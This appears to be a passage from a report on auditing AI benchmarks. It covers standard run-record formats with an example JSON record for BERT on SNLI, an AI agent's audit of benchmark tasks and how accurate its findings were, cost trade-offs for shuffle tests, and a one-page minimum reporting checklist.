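If an audit report exists only as prose, a leaderboard can't check or display it automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi released a file format for describing a test run and a 90-line program that checks whether a file has all the required fields and the right type of value in each. The program doesn't check whether the values are sensible, so it would accept a sampling temperature of 999. A leaderboard could require such a file with every score and show which fields are complete.

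A similar record for BERT's result on SNLI might look like this:

```json
{
  "benchmark": "SNLI",
  "reader": "BERT",
  "shuffles": 8,
  "delta_evi": 0.3671,
  "sd_between_shuffles": 0.0036,
  "accuracy_original": null,
  "interval_over_items": null,
  "not_reported": ["split", "checkpoint", "training_size",
                   "accuracy_original", "interval_over_items"]
}
```

The last entry lists the omissions. Without it, an empty value could mean that the auditor never ran the test, ran it without publishing the result, or decided that it didn't apply.

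Audit findings can also have a standard form. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Each finding includes a category, a severity from 0 to 2, the supporting files, an explanation of the problem, and a suggested fix. The agent found major problems, such as wrong answers or missing instructions, in 25.7% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues published all the findings.

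The findings are the agent's judgements, and some are likely to be wrong. One test compared them with 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently proposed to fix. The agent found 14 of these problems, or 17 counting partial matches. Of its 24 findings on those tasks, 58.3% clearly matched a problem on the list. More of the findings may be correct, because the list wasn't exhaustive.

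After Wang and colleagues removed the tasks with problems, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. These increases are weaker evidence of faulty tasks than they seem, because removing tasks that models often fail raises the average even if the tasks are sound.

This record format suits faults in individual tasks. An item-by-item inspection would miss SNLI's shortcut, which shows up only across many items. A record of that shortcut would need to apply to the whole dataset, give the hypothesis-only score as evidence, and link to the item-level results.

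### A shorter report for small teams

Filling most of the gaps in the SNLI report would have taken little work. Shao must have known the split, the checkpoints and the original accuracies in order to calculate ΔEvi. Five readers, nine runs each and 2,000 items make 90,000 predictions, which fit in a file of well under a megabyte if each label is a single letter. Anyone could calculate the paired intervals and the accuracy for each label from that file. A workshop paper has little room for such details, but an accompanying file could include them.

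Writing everything down by hand takes time, and Reuel and colleagues point out that people have rarely adopted forms they have to fill in manually. Moghadasi and Ghaderi instead added about 30 lines of code to each of two agent programs so that the programs save a record at the end of every run. After that, each new record takes almost no extra work.

Extra model runs are the larger expense. With 2,000 items, one reader needs 18,000 predictions for the original run and eight shuffles, or 42,000 with 20 shuffles. This hardly matters for BERT, but it could be expensive for a commercial model with long documents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to weigh thoroughness against cost and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

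If the benchmark has enough items, a team on a fixed budget should usually test more items and shuffle each one fewer times. Suppose the difference between an item's original and shuffled results has a variance of 0.158, as in the earlier example, and a third of that variance comes from the items and two-thirds from the shuffles. Both designs below use 18,000 predictions.

| Items | Shuffles | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
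|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8 | (0.053 + 0.106 / 8) / 2,000 | 0.0057 |
| 6,000 | 2 | (0.053 + 0.106 / 2) / 6,000 | 0.0042 |

Two shuffles are too few for a permutation test, so the team would have to rely on the paired interval.

A minimum report could fit on one page:

1. The benchmark's release and split, the number of items and the label counts.
2. The metadata fields, the accuracy of the metadata predictor and the chance rate.
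3. The exact reader, with its training size and seed or its full prompt.
4. The donor rule, the number of shuffles and their seeds.
5. Accuracy with the original evidence, with shuffled evidence and with the query alone, plus a paired interval for ΔEvi.
6. The share of inputs that the shuffle changed and, for a chatbot, the share of readable replies in each run.
7. The margin for "near zero", set before the first run.

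The team should also publish the predictions and the code. This version leaves out the evidence-only ablation, edited evidence, the positive control and the stronger-reader rerun, so the team should present its result as applying to a single reader and leave judgment of the benchmark to someone who can run more of these checks.
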